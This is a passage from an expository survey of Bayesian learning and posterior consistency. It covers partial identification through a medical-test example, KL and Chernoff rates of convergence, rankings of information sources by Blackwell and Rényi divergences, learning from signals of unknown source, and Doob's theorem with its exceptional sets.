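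When the parameter is infinite-dimensional, however, an observer can learn a component that the data do not identify, without having ruled out any of its values in advance. Suppose there are infinitely many hospitals, each with its own success rate, and an observer's prior treats these rates as independent draws from a distribution with unknown mean γ. Patients' outcomes depend only on the success rates, so once the rates are known, γ makes no difference to the data. But by the law of large numbers, the average rate over all the hospitals almost surely equals γ under the observer's prior, so someone who learned every rate would also learn γ. In terms of the general rule, P(γ | φ₀) is then a point mass. Florens and Simoni prove similar results for models in which a random function or an unknown distribution describes the differences between individuals. The conclusion still depends on the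 observer being right about how the rates arise.

### When the signals narrow the parameter down to a set

In many cases, the data narrow a quantity down without determining it. The quantity's identified set contains every value compatible with the true distribution of the observations and the observer's assumptions. If the set has only one member, the quantity is identifiable in the ordinary sense.

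San Martín and González discuss a medical test whose accuracy is unknown. Let α be the share of ill people who test positive, β the share of healthy people who test negative, and ω the share of the population who are ill. The probability that a randomly chosen person tests positive is

p = αω + (1 − β)(1 − ω).

An observer who sees only test results can learn p, the share of people who test positive, but not the share who are ill, the test's sensitivity α or its specificity β, which together determine p. Suppose that 20% of people test positive. If α and β are both 0.9, then 12.5% of the population is ill. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.95, then 20% is ill. If α is 1 and β is 0.8, then nobody is ill and every positive result is false.

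If the observer knows that α and β are both at least 0.9, the identified set for ω is the interval from 11.1% to 22.2%, and further tests will not narrow it. The lower end corresponds to a test that detects every case but also flags one healthy person in ten, and the upper end to a test that never flags a healthy person but misses one case in ten.

The observer's beliefs within the set depend on the prior. Suppose the observer thinks the test must be one of these two extreme types and has a uniform prior on ω under each. If 20% of people test positive, the odds between the two types do not change, because a positive rate of 20% is equally likely a priori under both. If the observer began with even odds, they end up with probability one half on 11.1% and one half on 22.2%.

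At other positive rates, the same observer learns both the test's type and the share of people who are ill. If only 5% of people test positive, for example, the test cannot be the type with false alarms, which would produce a rate of at least 10%, so the observer knows which type it is and that 5.6% of people are ill. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) calls this indirect learning, which happens because the identified quantity limits the possible values of the unidentified one.

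The same paper considers researchers who are tempted to assume a convenient restriction, such as no false alarms, because it would make the quantity of interest identifiable. Instead of assuming the restriction, they give it some prior probability. In some models, the data never change the odds between the restricted model and the general one. In others, the data eventually refute a false restriction at some parameter values, but at others its probability converges to a positive number. The medical test is of the second kind. Suppose the test misses one case in ten and does produce false alarms. A positive rate of 95% would eventually refute the restriction, because without false alarms the rate could not exceed 90%, but a rate of 20% never would.

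#### Learning the set itself

An observer can learn the identified set without learning where in it the truth lies, because p is identifiable and determines the set. For positive rates between 10% and 90%, the interval for ω runs from (p − 0.1)/0.9 to p/0.9. After 200 positive results in 1,000 tests, the posterior standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points for p and 1.4 for each end of the interval. After 100,000 tests with the same positive rate, the standard deviation for each end falls to 0.14 points, but the interval is still 11.1 points wide.

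*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) proves a general version of this result for economic models of discrete outcomes, such as firms' decisions to enter a market. In these models, the probability of each outcome given the observed circumstances determines the identified set for the quantities of interest. Tamer and Walker place a prior on these probabilities rather than on the quantities themselves. They compare sets using the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every point of each set is close to some point of the other. Under their assumptions, for any ε above 0, the posterior probability that the identified set is at least ε away from the true one tends to zero in probability. This corresponds to the date-by-date definition of learning.

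Tamer and Walker assume that the model is correct and that the posterior on the outcome probabilities converges to the truth. They also need the identified set to vary continuously enough with those probabilities. To see why, suppose γ lies between 0 and 1 and the model requires that γ × |p − 0.2| = 0. If p is exactly 0.2, γ can be anything in that interval, but for any other p, γ must be 0. An observer with a smooth prior on p always gives probability zero to p = 0.2. So if p is 0.2, the observer is certain at every date that the identified set contains only 0, although it is the whole interval.

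Learning the set avoids the permanent influence of the prior, but the observer can then say only that between 11.1% and 22.2% of people are ill, not how probable it is that the share exceeds 15%. For those who need such a probability, Florens and Simoni suggest adding a prior within the set as a separate step. The data will not correct this added prior, but it is clear which part of the conclusion depends on it.

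### When identifiability is enough

Identifiability is necessary for individual learning whenever each value has positive prior probability. If Θ is finite and the signals are i.i.d., it is also sufficient.

When θ can take infinitely many values, identifiability alone does not guarantee learning at every value, because values far from the truth may give signal distributions arbitrarily close to the true one. Florens and Simoni show that with i.i.d. signals an observer still learns whatever is identified, but only with probability one under the observer's own measure P, so learning may fail at particular values. Dufour and Hsiao treat identifiability and the existence of a consistent estimator as equivalent for most practical purposes, but they mention "pathological cases" in which an identified model has no consistent estimator.

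If the signals are not i.i.d., the observer may never learn θ, even if θ is identifiable and has only two possible values. This can happen when informative signals fade or stop. If the running example is cut off after ten signals, A and B still give different distributions of histories, so θ is identifiable, but ten signals may not be enough for the observer to learn it.

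## Finitely many possible values: why beliefs converge and how fast

Suppose that Θ is finite, the prior gives every value positive probability, signals are i.i.d. given θ, and θ is identifiable. Then, for every θ in Θ, the posterior probability of θ tends to 1 almost surely under P^θ.

### The proof

Let θ be the true value and θ′ a false one, and write P^θ(x) for the probability of a single signal x under θ. The likelihood ratio of a history is the product of the likelihood ratios of its signals, so its logarithm is a sum:

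log [P^θ(h_t) / P^θ′(h_t)] = Σ log [P^θ(x_s) / P^θ′(x_s)], summing over the periods s = 0, ..., t−1.

Logarithms here are natural. In the running example, where signals match the parameter with probability 0.7, each signal a adds log(7/3) = 0.847 to the log odds on A, and each signal b subtracts the same amount.

When θ is true, the terms of the sum are i.i.d. Their mean is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

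D(θ, θ′) = Σ P^θ(x) log [P^θ(x) / P^θ′(x)], summing over the possible signals x.

In the example, this average is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339. It is positive, so signals favour the truth on average even though each b favours the wrong value.

The same holds for any two different distributions. The proof uses the fact that log y is at most y − 1, with equality only when y = 1. Setting y = P^θ′(x)/P^θ(x) gives

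−D(θ, θ′) = Σ P^θ(x) log [P^θ′(x) / P^θ(x)] ≤ Σ [P^θ′(x) − P^θ(x)] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the signals that are possible under θ. The last inequality holds because the probabilities P^θ(x) add up to 1 over these signals and the probabilities P^θ′(x) add up to at most 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if every signal has the same probability under both values, which identifiability rules out.

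By the strong law of large numbers, the log likelihood ratio divided by t tends to D(θ, θ′), which is positive. The likelihood ratio itself therefore grows roughly like e^(D(θ, θ′)t). To finish the proof, note that

1 − P(θ | h_t) ≤ Σ (p(θ′)/p(θ)) × (P^θ′(h_t)/P^θ(h_t)), summing over the false values θ′.

The right side has finitely many terms and each tends to 0, so the posterior on θ tends to 1. If some values are observationally equivalent to θ, then by the same proof the posterior on θ's cell of the identification partition tends to 1.

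The divergence depends on which value is true. If a signal matches the true value with probability 0.7 when A is true and 0.6 when B is true, the log odds in favor of the true value grow by an average of 0.184 per signal under A and 0.192 under B.

### Signals that are impossible under some values

If a signal is possible under θ but impossible under θ′, then D(θ, θ′) is infinite. The theorem still holds, because when θ is true, the signal almost surely appears at some date, and the observer then rules out θ′ for good. Signals that are impossible under the true value never appear, so the observer never rules out the truth.

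A machine is either sound and never makes a defective part, or faulty and makes one defective part in ten on average. An inspector starts with even odds. If the machine is faulty, the first defective part proves it, and that part is the tenth on average. Until then, each good part multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by 1/0.9. The first 20 parts from a faulty machine are all good with probability 12%, which would leave the inspector 89% sure that the machine is sound. If the machine really is sound, no part proves it, but each one raises the log odds that it is sound by 0.105. The divergence is therefore infinite when the machine is faulty and 0.105 when it is sound.

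In their 2006 draft, Cripps and colleagues exclude such signals by assuming that every signal has positive probability under every value. They describe this assumption as "merely for convenience", which is right for a single observer. In the 2024 paper, Cripps makes the stronger assumption that any pair of signals can occur together under every value, but needs it only for what agents infer about one another.

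### Countably many values

The last step of the proof fails when Θ is infinite, because infinitely many terms can each tend to 0 while their sum does not. If Θ is countable, the same conclusion follows from a different argument. By the law of large numbers, the share of each signal in the history tends to its probability under the true value. Since no two values give the same probabilities, the infinite sequence of signals almost surely reveals θ. The posterior on the true value therefore tends to 1 by Lévy's upward theorem, which *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* also uses.

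This holds without exceptions if every value has positive prior probability. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* notes that Doob's theorem also implies convergence at any value where the prior puts a point mass. The values can be probability densities, as in *L-Divergence Consistency for a Discrete Prior*, where the observer assigns positive prior probability to each of a countable list of candidate densities.

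With infinitely many possible values, learning may not be exponentially fast. For example, if a coin's possible biases are 1/2, 1/2 + 1/3, 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, and the true bias is 1/2, then the divergence from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/n is about 2/n². For the bias 0.51 it is 0.0002, so the observer needs about 23,000 tosses to raise the odds of 1/2 against 0.51 by a factor of 100. Infinitely many of the possible biases are even closer to 1/2, so the posterior on 1/2 approaches 1 more slowly than any exponential rate. Learning is slower still in richer spaces. According to *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity* (2024), the rate is polynomial when the parameter is infinite-dimensional.

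### A guarantee for typical histories

Cripps derives a bound on how confident the observer is at a given date, which the law of large numbers doesn't provide. The bound applies to histories in which the signal frequencies are close to those expected under the true value.

Let f be the observed frequencies, and let D(f, θ) be their KL divergence from the distribution of signals under θ. The log posterior odds are then exactly

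log [P(θ′ | h_t) / P(θ | h_t)] = log [p(θ′)/p(θ)] − t × [D(f, θ′) − D(f, θ)].

The last bracket measures how much better θ fits the observed frequencies than θ′ does. If the frequencies are exactly those expected under θ, the bracket equals D(θ, θ′), which is positive for every θ′ outside θ's cell. Since the bracket changes continuously with f, and there are finitely many values, it stays above some positive number b whenever f is close enough to what θ predicts. Each value θ′ outside the cell then has a posterior of at most (p(θ′)/p(θ)) e^(−bt). Adding these up, the posterior on the cell Q that contains θ satisfies

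P(Q | h_t) ≥ 1 − e^(−bt)/p(θ).

If θ is identifiable, Q contains only θ. In the running example, suppose that A is true and between 60% and 80% of the signals are a's. Then b is 0.2 × 0.847 = 0.169. For the sceptic whose prior on A is 0.01, the bound after 50 signals is 0.979, almost exactly the true posterior in the worst case, when 60% are a's. After ten signals the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

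The 2006 draft by Cripps and colleagues shows how b shrinks as the observed frequencies move away from the expected ones. In their version, the average growth of the log odds is at least the KL divergence minus a constant times the distance between the two sets of frequencies.

The observer's frequencies may also fall outside the range. Cripps uses Sanov's theorem to show that this has probability at most (t+1)^k e^(−αt), where k is the number of possible signals and α is the smallest divergence D(f, θ) over all frequencies f outside the range. For a range of 60% to 80%, α is 0.0226. After 100 signals the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative, although the actual probability is about 2%. After 1,000 signals the bound is 0.00016. Together, the two bounds prove learning in the date-by-date sense and give an explicit probability and confidence level for each date.

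There is a trade-off in choosing the range. A wider one makes atypical histories rarer but gives a weaker guarantee within the range.

### How fast the odds grow

When A is true, a typical history of t signals has about 0.7t a's, so the odds on A are about e^(0.339t). They double about every two signals.

A bad prior therefore delays learning by only a fixed number of signals. Compared with even odds, a prior of 0.01 on the truth lowers the starting odds by a factor of 99. The observer needs log(99)/0.339, or about 14, extra signals to make up for this, whatever level of confidence they want to reach. With a prior of one in a million, the observer needs about 41 extra signals.

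With several false values, the one closest to the truth in KL divergence takes longest to rule out. *Learning without recall in directed circles and rooted trees* (2016) shows that, for an observer with finitely many possible values, the posterior on the truth approaches 1 at an exponential rate equal to the smallest divergence from the truth to any false value. In the earlier example of a coin whose probability of heads is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.1, with equal priors and a true value of 0.6, the divergence is 0.75 for 0.1 and 0.023 for 0.7. After 100 tosses, the odds are typically about 10^32 to 1 against 0.1 but only about 10 to 1 against 0.7.

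The observer's forecasts improve just as quickly. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which studies traders who bet on a repeated random event, shows that if a Bayesian trader considers finitely many models and one of them is correct, the trader's predicted probabilities converge exponentially fast to the true ones. In the running example, the observer's probability that the next signal is a differs from 0.7 by 0.4 times the posterior on B. Someone who forecast with the share of a's seen so far would typically still be off by almost five percentage points after 100 signals. The observer does much better because they know in advance that the probability is either 0.7 or 0.3.

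### How fast the chance of error falls

If the observer has even prior odds and must guess θ after t signals, the best guess is whichever letter has appeared more often. In the table, a tie counts as half an error.

| Signals seen | Typical odds on the true value | Chance of guessing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 to 1 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 880 to 1 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 23 million to 1 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^14 to 1 | 0.000016 |
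| 200 | 3 × 10^29 to 1 | 0.000000002 |

The chance of error falls much more slowly than the typical odds rise. Its exponential rate is only 0.087 per signal, about a quarter of 0.339. This is the Chernoff rate, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff. For any two values θ and θ′, it is

C(θ, θ′) = −log min Σ P^θ(x)^s P^θ′(x)^(1−s),

where the sum runs over the signals and the minimum is over s between 0 and 1. In the example the minimum is at s = 1/2, which gives −log(2√0.21) = 0.087.

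The two rates differ because they describe different histories. The KL rate describes typical histories, in which about 70% of the signals are a's when A is true. But the observer guesses wrong only in rare histories where b's are at least as common as a's. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of such a history falls at a rate equal to the divergence of an even split from the 70–30 split, which is 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087. Cripps's trade-off leads to the same number, because as the range of acceptable frequencies widens towards an even split, b falls to 0 and the exponent for a share of a's below the range rises to 0.087.

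After 100 signals, the observer typically gives the false value a probability of 2 × 10^−15. The observer still guesses wrong 16 times in a million, but is rarely very confident when wrong. Of the histories in which b's outnumber a's, 61% contain exactly 49 a's and 51 b's, which leaves the observer only 84% sure of B. Near-ties are rare, but they also account for most of the average posterior on the false value, which therefore falls at the Chernoff rate too.

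A source can have an infinite KL divergence and still have a lower Chernoff rate than the running example. Suppose a source reveals θ with probability 0.05 each period and otherwise sends a blank signal. The observer typically becomes certain after about 20 signals. But with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, the first 100 signals are all blank and the observer must guess at random. The chance of error after 100 signals is therefore 0.3%, almost 200 times that of the source with accuracy 0.7.

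The prior changes the chance of error by a roughly constant factor but does not change the rate at which it falls. When A is true, the sceptic with a prior of 0.01 on A is about 7.5 times as likely to favour the wrong value as the observer with even odds, after 100 signals and after 200.

With more than two possible values, the overall chance of error falls at the lowest Chernoff rate of any pair. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) restates this standard result before extending it to other kinds of loss. For the coin with three possible biases, the hardest pair to distinguish is 0.6 and 0.7, whose Chernoff rate is 0.0055, so in the long run each tenfold reduction in the chance of error takes about 420 more tosses. If the bias is 0.1, the observer will find out much sooner, but the overall chance of error also includes the cases where the bias is 0.6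 or 0.7.

### Which source is better in the long run?

By the statistician David Blackwell's standard, one source of signals is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, does at least as well with a signal from it. Blackwell showed that this is the case only if adding noise to the better source's signals can reproduce the other's signals. The standard is so demanding that most pairs of sources cannot be ranked by it.

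Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, show that almost all pairs can be ranked when signals are plentiful. Their decision-maker chooses how many signals to buy, sees them all at once and then picks one of finitely many actions. With perfect information, the decision-maker would always pick the best action. With n signals, the expected payoff falls short of this by approximately

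c ρ^n / √n, where ρ = e^(−C)

and C is the Chernoff rate. The constant c depends on the prior and payoffs, but ρ depends only on the source. In the long run, therefore, everyone prefers the source with the lower ρ, although how many signals it takes for them to agree depends on the decision. With many possible values, ρ comes from the two that are hardest to tell apart, whatever the prior and the payoffs.

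Moscarini and Smith don't rank sources by KL divergence because a decision-maker who buys signals doesn't yet know θ and must average over everything that could happen, including the rare misleading histories. They contrast this with the economist Alvaro Sandroni's research on which traders come to dominate a market, which holds the true value fixed and where KL divergence is the right measure.

The value of an extra signal eventually falls exponentially as signals accumulate, so the number a decision-maker buys grows only logarithmically as the price falls. With signals of accuracy 0.7, the decision-maker buys about 26 more each time the price falls tenfold. At low prices, a decision-maker buys fewer signals from a better source, because the first signals leave less to learn.

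The exact formula does not apply to sources whose log likelihood ratios are all evenly spaced. The running example is such a source, since every signal moves the log odds up or down by 0.847. The exponential rate is still correct for these sources, but the value of extra signals doesn't fall smoothly. For example, an observer with even prior odds who has seen nine signals gains nothing from a tenth when guessing θ, because the tenth can at most create a tie.

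#### Agreement at the same sample size

The number of signals needed in Moscarini and Smith's ranking can vary across decisions with no upper bound. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, ask when one source is better for every decision at once. They say one source dominates another in large samples if n signals from it are better in Blackwell's sense than n signals from the other, for every n above some threshold.

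For two possible values, the answer depends on the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order s is

R_s(θ, θ′) = (1/(s−1)) × log Σ P^θ(x)^s P^θ′(x)^(1−s).

As s tends to 1, the Rényi divergence of order s becomes the KL divergence. Orders between 0 and 1 determine the Chernoff rate, and as s grows without limit, the divergence approaches the largest log likelihood ratio a single signal can provide. Mu and colleagues prove that one source dominates another in large samples if and only if its Rényi divergence is higher at every positive order, whichever of the two values is true. The theorem requires that likelihood ratios be bounded and that the strongest possible signals from the two sources differ in strength.

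The ranking of two sources can reverse as signals accumulate, as in an example that Mu and colleagues take from the economist Yaron Azrieli. One source reveals θ half the time and is otherwise uninformative. The other is right 90% of the time. After one signal, an observer with even prior odds guesses correctly 75% of the time with the first source and 90% with the second. But the first source has the higher Chernoff rate, 0.69 against 0.51, and from ten signals onwards it gives the lower chance of error. After 20 signals, the chance of error is about one in two million with the first source and one in 250,000 with the second.

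Other pairs never become comparable. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, θ is 0 or 1, and the first source has accuracy 2/3 under both values. The second sends a low signal with probability 1/3 when θ is 0 and 1/9 when θ is 1. The first source has the higher Chernoff rate, so it comes first in Moscarini and Smith's ranking. But its strongest evidence for 0 has a likelihood ratio of only 2, while a low signal from the second source has a ratio of 3. If the odds start even, n signals can raise the odds on 0 to 3^n to 1 with the second source, but to at most 2^n to 1 with the first. So for every n, some action is risky enough that only signals from the second source could justify it.

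The two rankings differ because Moscarini and Smith fix the decision and let the number of signals grow, while Mu and colleagues fix the number of signals and allow any decision, including those that require extreme confidence. When the decision is fixed, its stakes eventually become small relative to the evidence. The first ranking is more useful for most purposes, since an observer usually has a particular decision to make. The second is safer for someone who must choose a source without knowing how others will use its signals.

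Mu and colleagues left open the case of more than two values. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) gives conditions that are sufficient, and almost always necessary, for any finite number of values. It uses a version of the Rényi divergences that compares several distributions at once. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) extends the comparison to sources with signals that are impossible under some values.

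### When the observer cannot see where a signal came from

People often learn from many sources of varying quality. A reader of restaurant reviews may know who wrote each one or may see only how many were good and how many were bad. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) ask how much extra data can make up for not knowing the source.

In Immorlica and colleagues' main model, θ is 0 or 1, and so is every signal. Each period, a new source is drawn at random from a known distribution. A source-aware learner sees both the source and its signal, while a source-blind learner sees only the signal. They assume that a signal of 1 is never evidence for 0 and a signal of 0 is never evidence for 1, whatever the source, though some sources may be uninformative.

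For the source-blind learner, only the average source matters. Let x be the average probability that the signal is 0 when θ is 0, and y the average probability that it is 1 when θ is 1. Immorlica and colleagues measure the informativeness of the average source by

ε = x + y − 1.

This is 0 if the average source is uninformative and 1 if every source always reveals the truth. For signals of accuracy 0.7, it is 0.4.

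Knowing each signal's source helps most when the sources differ as much as possible. With an average accuracy of 0.7, this means 40% of sources always reveal θ, 30% always send 0 and 30% always send 1. A learner who knows the sources ignores the constant ones and becomes certain as soon as a revealing one appears. The chance that none has appeared after n signals is (1 − ε)^n, where ε = 0.4 is the share of revealing sources. A learner who doesn't know the sources sees the same signals as the observer in the running example.

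The ratio of the two learners' Chernoff rates is therefore at most

2 log(1 − ε) / log(1 − ε²),

which is close to 2/ε when ε is small. At an average accuracy of 0.7, the source-blind learner needs at most about 5.9 times as much data in the long run. The ratio is lower in small samples. In the extreme case just described, a source-aware learner has a 0.3% chance of guessing wrong after ten signals, and a source-blind learner reaches the same level after 43. For average accuracies of 0.75 and 0.51, Immorlica and colleagues give maximum ratios of 8 and 200, but their formula gives about 4.8 and 101.

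To see where 1/ε comes from, suppose that one source in fifty is revealing and the rest are constant, half sending 0 and half sending 1. A source-aware learner needs about 50 signals, or 1/ε, to find a revealing one. A source-blind learner has to detect that 51% of signals, rather than 50%, match the truth. Random variation in the share of matches shrinks only with the square root of the number of signals, so this takes a number of signals proportional to 1/ε². The source-blind learner therefore needs more signals than the source-aware learner by a factor proportional to 1/ε.

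Immorlica and colleagues make a stronger claim, that this much extra data makes the source-blind learner at least as well informed in Blackwell's sense. That cannot be true when some sources reveal θ outright, because the source-aware learner may become certain while the source-blind learner never does. However many signals the source-blind learner has, some action will be too risky for them to take. The theorem itself gives an upper limit on how many source-blind signals one source-aware signal is guaranteed to be worth for every decision, not the number that would always be enough to replace it. The factor of 1/ε holds for the long-run chance of error, and therefore for any fixed decision with finitely many actions.

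The assumption that no source misleads is essential. If half the sources always tell the truth and half always lie, a source-aware learner knows θ after one signal, because a known liar is as informative as a truthful source. The source-blind learner sees 0s and 1s with equal probability whatever θ is, so it cannot learn θ from any number of signals.

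## Doob's theorem: convergence for almost every value under the prior

The proof for finitely many values compares the truth with each alternative and adds up the results. This doesn't work when θ can be any number in an interval. Doob's theorem covers that case and far more general ones under very weak assumptions, but beliefs may still fail to converge to the truth for a set of values with prior probability zero.

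### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

Miller states the theorem in modern form. The signals are i.i.d. given θ, and θ is identifiable. Two further assumptions are technical.

The set of signals and the set Θ must be Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two points. It is separable if some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on the real line. It is complete if every sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. On the real line, the Borel subsets include all intervals and every set formed from them by countably many set operations. Finite sets, the real line, the plane and many spaces of functions qualify.

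For every measurable set A of signals, the probability P^θ(A) must also be a measurable function of θ. Otherwise, the average of P^θ(A) over the prior might not exist, and the observer's overall measure P would be undefined. Models used in practice almost always satisfy this condition.

The theorem has two parts. Let g be any measurable function of θ for which the prior expectation of |g(θ)| is finite. Then

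E[g(θ) | h_t] → g(θ) almost surely under P.

Secondly, there is a set Θ₁ with prior probability 1 such that, for every θ in Θ₁ and every neighbourhood B of θ,

P(B | h_t) → 1 almost surely under P^θ.

The posterior is therefore consistent at every value in Θ₁. The theorem doesn't require the signals to have densities or their distribution to vary continuously with θ, and Θ may have infinitely many dimensions. Identifiability is automatic if the parameter is the unknown distribution of signals itself, as in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016).

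### The proof

The observer's expectation of g(θ) is a martingale, for the same reason posteriors are. It therefore converges to E[g(θ) | h_∞], the expectation given the infinite history. If g is unbounded, this step uses the assumption that |g(θ)| has a finite expectation, which keeps rare but very large values of g from distorting the limit. The rest of the proof shows that the infinite history reveals θ, so this limit is g(θ).

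By the strong law of large numbers, the share of signals that fall in a set A almost surely tends to P^θ(A). Miller applies this to a countable collection of sets that determines the distribution. For real-valued signals, the sets "all numbers up to r", for every rational r, are enough. Convergence fails with probability zero for each set, and there are countably many sets, so with probability one the shares converge for all of them.

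The argument would fail if it used every measurable set. Suppose the signals have a continuous distribution, and let A be the set of signals in the observer's history. This set has probability zero, yet every signal the observer sees falls in it.

If θ and θ′ are different values, then by identifiability they give different probabilities to at least one set in the countable collection. In a single history, the share of signals that fall in that set cannot converge to both probabilities, so each history matches at most one value of θ. Almost every history matches the true value. This defines a function f that recovers the parameter from the infinite history.

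#### The hard step

The proof must also show that f is measurable, which is the difficult part. A conditional expectation given the history must be a measurable function of the history, because its definition requires averaging it over sets of histories. If f were not measurable, the history would still determine θ, but it would not follow that E[g(θ) | h_∞] equals g(θ).

The set of matching pairs, each made up of a history and a parameter value, is measurable. But f is defined on histories alone, and dropping the parameter value from each pair in a measurable set can leave a set of histories that is not measurable. Miller solves this with a deep theorem of Lusin, Souslin and Kuratowski. In the spaces that Doob's theorem allows, a measurable function that is one-to-one on a measurable set has a measurable image and a measurable inverse. The theorem applies to the function that takes each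 matching pair to its history, which is one-to-one because no history matches two parameter values.

In his lecture, Doob listed the measurability of the recovered parameter as a separate hypothesis. According to Locker, Doob then remarked that it follows from the other two, which he found "somewhat surprising". Miller calls Doob's original justification "hardly even a sketch", and wrote out the full argument because most later versions covered only special cases or left details to the reader.

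#### From expectations to neighbourhoods

Because f is measurable, the infinite history determines g(θ), so E[g(θ) | h_∞] = g(θ) almost surely under P. This proves the first part of the theorem.

Convergence has probability 1 under P, which is the average of the measures P^θ over the prior. An average of numbers that are at most 1 can equal 1 only if almost all of them equal 1, so convergence also has probability 1 under P^θ for almost every θ. This argument leaves open that convergence may fail on a set of θ with prior probability zero, which is why the theorem allows exceptions.

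Now let g be 1 inside some set C of parameter values and 0 outside it. The expectation of g(θ) is the posterior probability of C, which tends to 1 if θ is in C and to 0 if it isn't, except at values with total prior probability zero. Miller applies this to a countable family of sets, chosen so that every neighbourhood B of any θ contains a set C from the family with θ in it. On the real line, the open intervals with rational endpoints form such a family. Each set has its own exceptional values, but the family is countable, so all the exceptional values together have prior probability zero. At any other θ, the posterior probability of C tends to 1, and so does that of B, because B contains C.

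The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption only to construct f, and it would work with any other way of recovering θ from the infinite history. Lijoi, Pruenster and Walker extend the theorem to unknown densities and present it as a result about consistent estimators. If some estimator converges to the parameter, the posterior does too, for almost every value under the prior. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that when signals are independent but their distributions change over time, whether such a theorem holds depends on whether the possible infinite histories separate the parameter values, and they give an example where the theorem fails.

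### A coin of unknown bias

Let θ be a coin's probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After k heads in t tosses, the posterior is a beta distribution whose mean and variance are

m = (k + 1)/(t + 2) and m(1 − m)/(t + 3).

The table shows the results when exactly 70% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of the posterior |
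|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

For the coin, f is the limiting share of heads. As a limit of measurable functions, it is measurable, so we don't need the Lusin–Souslin–Kuratowski theorem here.

A hundred times as many tosses reduce the standard deviation to about a ninth of its former size. Doob's theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, because its proof shows only what beliefs converge to.

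The formulas also show that the posterior concentrates around the true bias for every bias from 0 to 1, whereas Doob's theorem alone could not rule out exceptions. If the bias is θ, then k/t almost surely tends to θ, and so does the posterior mean. The posterior variance is at most 1/(4(t + 3)), which tends to 0, so the posterior concentrates around θ by Chebyshev's inequality.

### How bad can the exceptions be?

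The observer in Liang's example, who starts out certain of one value, satisfies all the assumptions of Doob's theorem, with Θ₁ containing only that value. For instance, an observer who starts out certain that a coin is fair is still certain after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, even though that history is about 5 × 10^35 times more probable if the probability of heads is 0.7.

Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, use a prior of this kind to criticise the theorem. More broadly, they object that the theorem gives "no guidance" on what the exceptional set looks like. Miller replies that the example misses the point, because a better prior leads to a much better guarantee. If the prior has a density that is positive everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, any set with prior probability zero also has length zero. The exceptional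 set is then negligible by a standard that doesn't depend on the observer's prior. In several dimensions, the same holds with area or volume instead of length.

Miller's reply answers the example but not the broader complaint. As Miller accepts, the theorem still can't be used to determine whether the posterior is consistent at a given value. This matters because a set with prior probability zero can contain the values people care about. Suppose two drugs have unknown success rates, and the prior on the pair is uniform over a square. The pairs with equal success rates form a diagonal line, which has area zero and therefore prior probability zero. The theorem doesn't rule out inconsistency at every pair on that line. The posterior is in fact consistent at all of them, but showing this takes a direct calculation like the one for the coin.

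*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* accepts that Doob's conclusion may be all a Bayesian needs, but adds that "a frequentist demands strictly more". A Bayesian who trusts the prior gives probability zero to the values where convergence fails, though some philosophers regard that assurance as self-congratulation. A frequentist wants the method to work whatever the true value is, and so has to restrict the choice of prior.

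#### Giving important values positive probability

If a value has positive prior probability, the observer's beliefs converge to it when it is the truth. When Θ is countable, a prior can give every value positive probability, so there need not be any exceptions. On a continuum, an observer can ensure convergence at a particular value by giving it positive prior probability.

Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the coin is exactly fair is always zero. Suppose the observer instead gives exact fairness a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly over all biases. If half of the tosses land heads, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.73 after ten tosses, 0.89 after 100 and 0.96 after 1,000. The odds that it is fair grow only with the square root of the number of tosses, rather than exponentially as in the two-value example, because the alternatives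 include biases arbitrarily close to 1/2.

This method can cover countably many values, but it may create exceptions elsewhere. Suppose the observer gives every rational bias between 0 and 1 positive probability, with these probabilities adding up to 1/2, and again spreads the other half uniformly. By the first part of Doob's theorem, the posterior probability that the bias is rational tends to 1 at every rational value and to 0 at almost every irrational one.

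Some irrational values must be exceptions. When the bias is θ, the expected posterior probability of "rational" after t tosses is a polynomial in θ, and therefore continuous. This expectation tends to 1 at each rational θ, so every interval contains a smaller closed interval on which it exceeds 1/2 at some arbitrarily late date. We can then choose a nested sequence of such intervals, with ever later dates, so that each interval also avoids the next number on a list of all the rationals. At least one number lies in all the intervals, and it must be irrational. If it is the true bias, the expected posterior probability of "rational" exceeds 1/2 at infinitely many dates and so cannot tend to 0.

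The observer still learns the numerical value of such a bias as closely as desired, and fails to learn only whether it is rational. The bias is so close to certain rational numbers that the observer repeatedly takes it to be rational before seeing enough tosses to distinguish it from them.

#### Many dimensions

When Θ has finitely many dimensions, the posterior seems to concentrate around the true value with rare exceptions. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, argue that in an ordinary identifiable model of this kind, concentration can fail only if the true value is one of a few isolated values. That would happen only if a modeller knew the true value exactly and designed the model to hide it.

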